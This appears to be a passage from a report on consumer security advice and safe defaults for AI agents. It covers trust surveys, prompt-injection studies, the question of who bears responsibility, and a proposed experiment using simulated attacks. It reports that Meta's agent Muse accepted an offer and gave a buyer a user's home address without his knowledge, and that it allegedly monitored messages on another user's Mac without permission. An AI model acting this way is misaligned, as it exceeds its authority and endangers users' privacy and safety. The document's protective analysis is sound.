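A survey by Visa suggests that a familiar name can reassure people too. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* that 23% of 2,065 US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% would trust Visa to manage payments by an agent. Visa wants to provide this service, and the survey recorded opinions rather than payments. An established payment company may offer better fraud protection, so the extra trust could be justified.

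People can also grant too much access because they assume a safeguard exists. Grantham-Philips describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and told him Robb was there, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer turned up late at night. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, but he thought it would still ask him before accepting an offer or sharing his address.

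Robb's case shows why a statement such as "the agent asks before important actions" needs to specify which actions, though it can't show how common such misunderstandings are. Of the four possible effects, increased trust after reassurance has the most direct evidence, but it is still unproven that this trust leads people to grant more access.

### Does advice draw attention to the wrong threat?

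Much of the advice for the general public covers chats but not connected accounts. The habits that Grosse and Ebert found fit this pattern, since nearly everyone kept passwords out of their chats while more than a third uploaded material from other people. But many people already knew not to share passwords before chatbots existed, so AI advice may not have influenced that habit.

Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence that attention is limited. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, yet only 7.3% noticed the attack in it. Many were too absorbed in finishing the task. The researchers also argue that technical experts do worse because they check the quality of an agent's work but forget to question how the agent produced it. The evidence for this is weak, because with the one-time notice, 6.8% of the experts and 9.6% of other users noticed something, a difference that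 could easily be chance.

None of this shows that a tip about one threat makes people more vulnerable to another. The opposite may sometimes be true, since many participants in *Safety Nudges* said their caution carried over to chats without warnings. It is unknown whether caution about chatbot answers would also carry over to a browser extension or an agent's permissions.

### Who should carry the burden?

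AsiaOne reports that Singapore's agencies say users remain responsible for what their AI agents do and may be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, describes extensive work on the company's own defences, but he also thinks everyone needs to understand "responsible usage". He compares prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s.

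The AI industry states this position most fully in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers. It calls security a "shared responsibility": developers should make models more resistant to attack, the companies that offer agents should restrict and monitor them, and users should choose what to use an agent for and what access to give it. It includes users because the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

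Simon Willison calls delegating security decisions to users "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He thinks the average person never learned to avoid computer viruses, and that the most progress against them came on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. He also objects to comparing an AI agent with a trusted colleague, because the agent, unlike a colleague, faces no consequences for abusing that trust.

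The evidence mostly supports Willison on attacks that users would have to notice for themselves. Most people in the experiment by Li and colleagues missed such attacks, even with alerts. The Frontier Model Forum concedes part of his point by warning that people may click through approval requests and create an "illusion of oversight". It also recommends that guidance for each group cover only what that group directly controls. By this standard, it is reasonable to ask consumers to choose which accounts to connect, but not to detect hidden instructions.

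The law can shift some of the burden from consumers to businesses. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) is guidance for businesses that use agents to answer customers, process refunds or recommend products. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business is as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance is about businesses' agents and doesn't settle who pays when a consumer's own agent buys the wrong thing.

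Better safeguards might also help adoption. In a separate research paper, the CMA argues that agents without safeguards could undermine trust, which could hold back innovation and investment. If so, companies that protect their users by default may gain customers, though nobody has measured this effect either.

### What defaults can replace

Safe defaults protect even people who never read security advice. Only 14% of the users surveyed by Grosse and Ebert knew they could opt out of model training, so the provider's default will apply to most people. The Dutch study of smart devices also supported safe defaults.

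Several pieces of advice about agents could become defaults:

- The agent starts logged out, with no connected accounts, and asks for access when a task needs it.
- Permission lasts for one task and then expires. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising, but notes that it makes recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day, less convenient.
- Fixed rules in the software block data transfers to unfamiliar recipients, on the same principle as Lockdown Mode.
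- The agent asks before it gives a stranger the user's address, even if the user has chosen "always allow" for ordinary messages.

Operating systems can also limit what agents can access. In October 2026, Apple announced new controls for Macs because agents were getting broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", as Grantham-Philips reports. The announcement followed a dispute in which the columnist Jason Aten wrote that Meta's Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Meta replied that users had to turn on two separate settings to allow this, and Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions. A clear permission request from the operating system would make such disputes easier to resolve.

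Other decisions depend on what the user wants. In a study described in *PrivacySIM* (2026), 203 US adults chose which data a future AI assistant could share with which apps. They could allow or refuse each request permanently, or ask to decide again next time. Their answers varied widely, and few requests received the same answer from everyone. The same person might share their location with one app but not another.

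Default settings can't determine whether help with email is worth the risk to someone's privacy, or whether a particular buyer should have their address. The user also can't fully decide for other people. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to that. A sensible division is for the product to handle technical protection and for the user to decide which tasks and information to entrust to it.

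### An experiment that would settle most of this

Researchers could recruit adults who are new to agents, give each of them the same agent for a month and randomly assign them to different advice. Everyone would use a test mailbox, calendar and payment card with a small real balance. One group would receive no advice, and another would receive three short tips. The remaining groups would test particular claims:

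| What the group receives | What the researchers would look for |
|---|---|
| The same three tips with frightening stories | Fewer completed tasks than with the plain tips, without fewer successful attacks |
| The same three tips within a list of 20 | Fewer people who follow the three tips |
| A prominent "protected" badge and no advice | More connected accounts and looser permissions than with no advice |
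| Tips about prompt injection only | More people who install a fake add-on or call a false number than with no advice |
| Safer default settings and no advice | Fewer successful attacks than with the three tips, with as many tasks completed |

In every group, the researchers would record which accounts people connected, which permissions they chose, how many tasks the agent completed and how much time people spent supervising it. They would also send harmless simulated attacks, such as an email designed to make the agent forward a marked document to an address the researchers control. It would also help to ask people whether they regretted delegating, and why. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using OpenClaw, distinguishes people who regret delegating because of a poor result from those who feel the agent exceeded its authority.

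Such a study would need more people than most studies so far have had. If simulated attacks succeeded against 20% of people without advice and 10% of people with it, researchers would need about 200 people per group, or 1,400 in total, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 13% to 10% would take about 1,800 per group. Comparing many groups at once would take somewhat more people.

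The researchers would have to hide the timing of the attacks, or participants would watch for them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 people, shows one way to do this fairly. Participants were told at the start that they might see false information and received an explanation afterwards, and the experiment's analysis plan was published in advance.

People may take more risks with a test mailbox than with their own. OpenAI and Meta could check this by randomly varying the advice that new users of Dots and Muse see during setup. They would need users' consent to send simulated attacks to real accounts, but even without such attacks they could compare how many accounts each group connects, how many tasks it completes and how many prompt injections the detectors catch.
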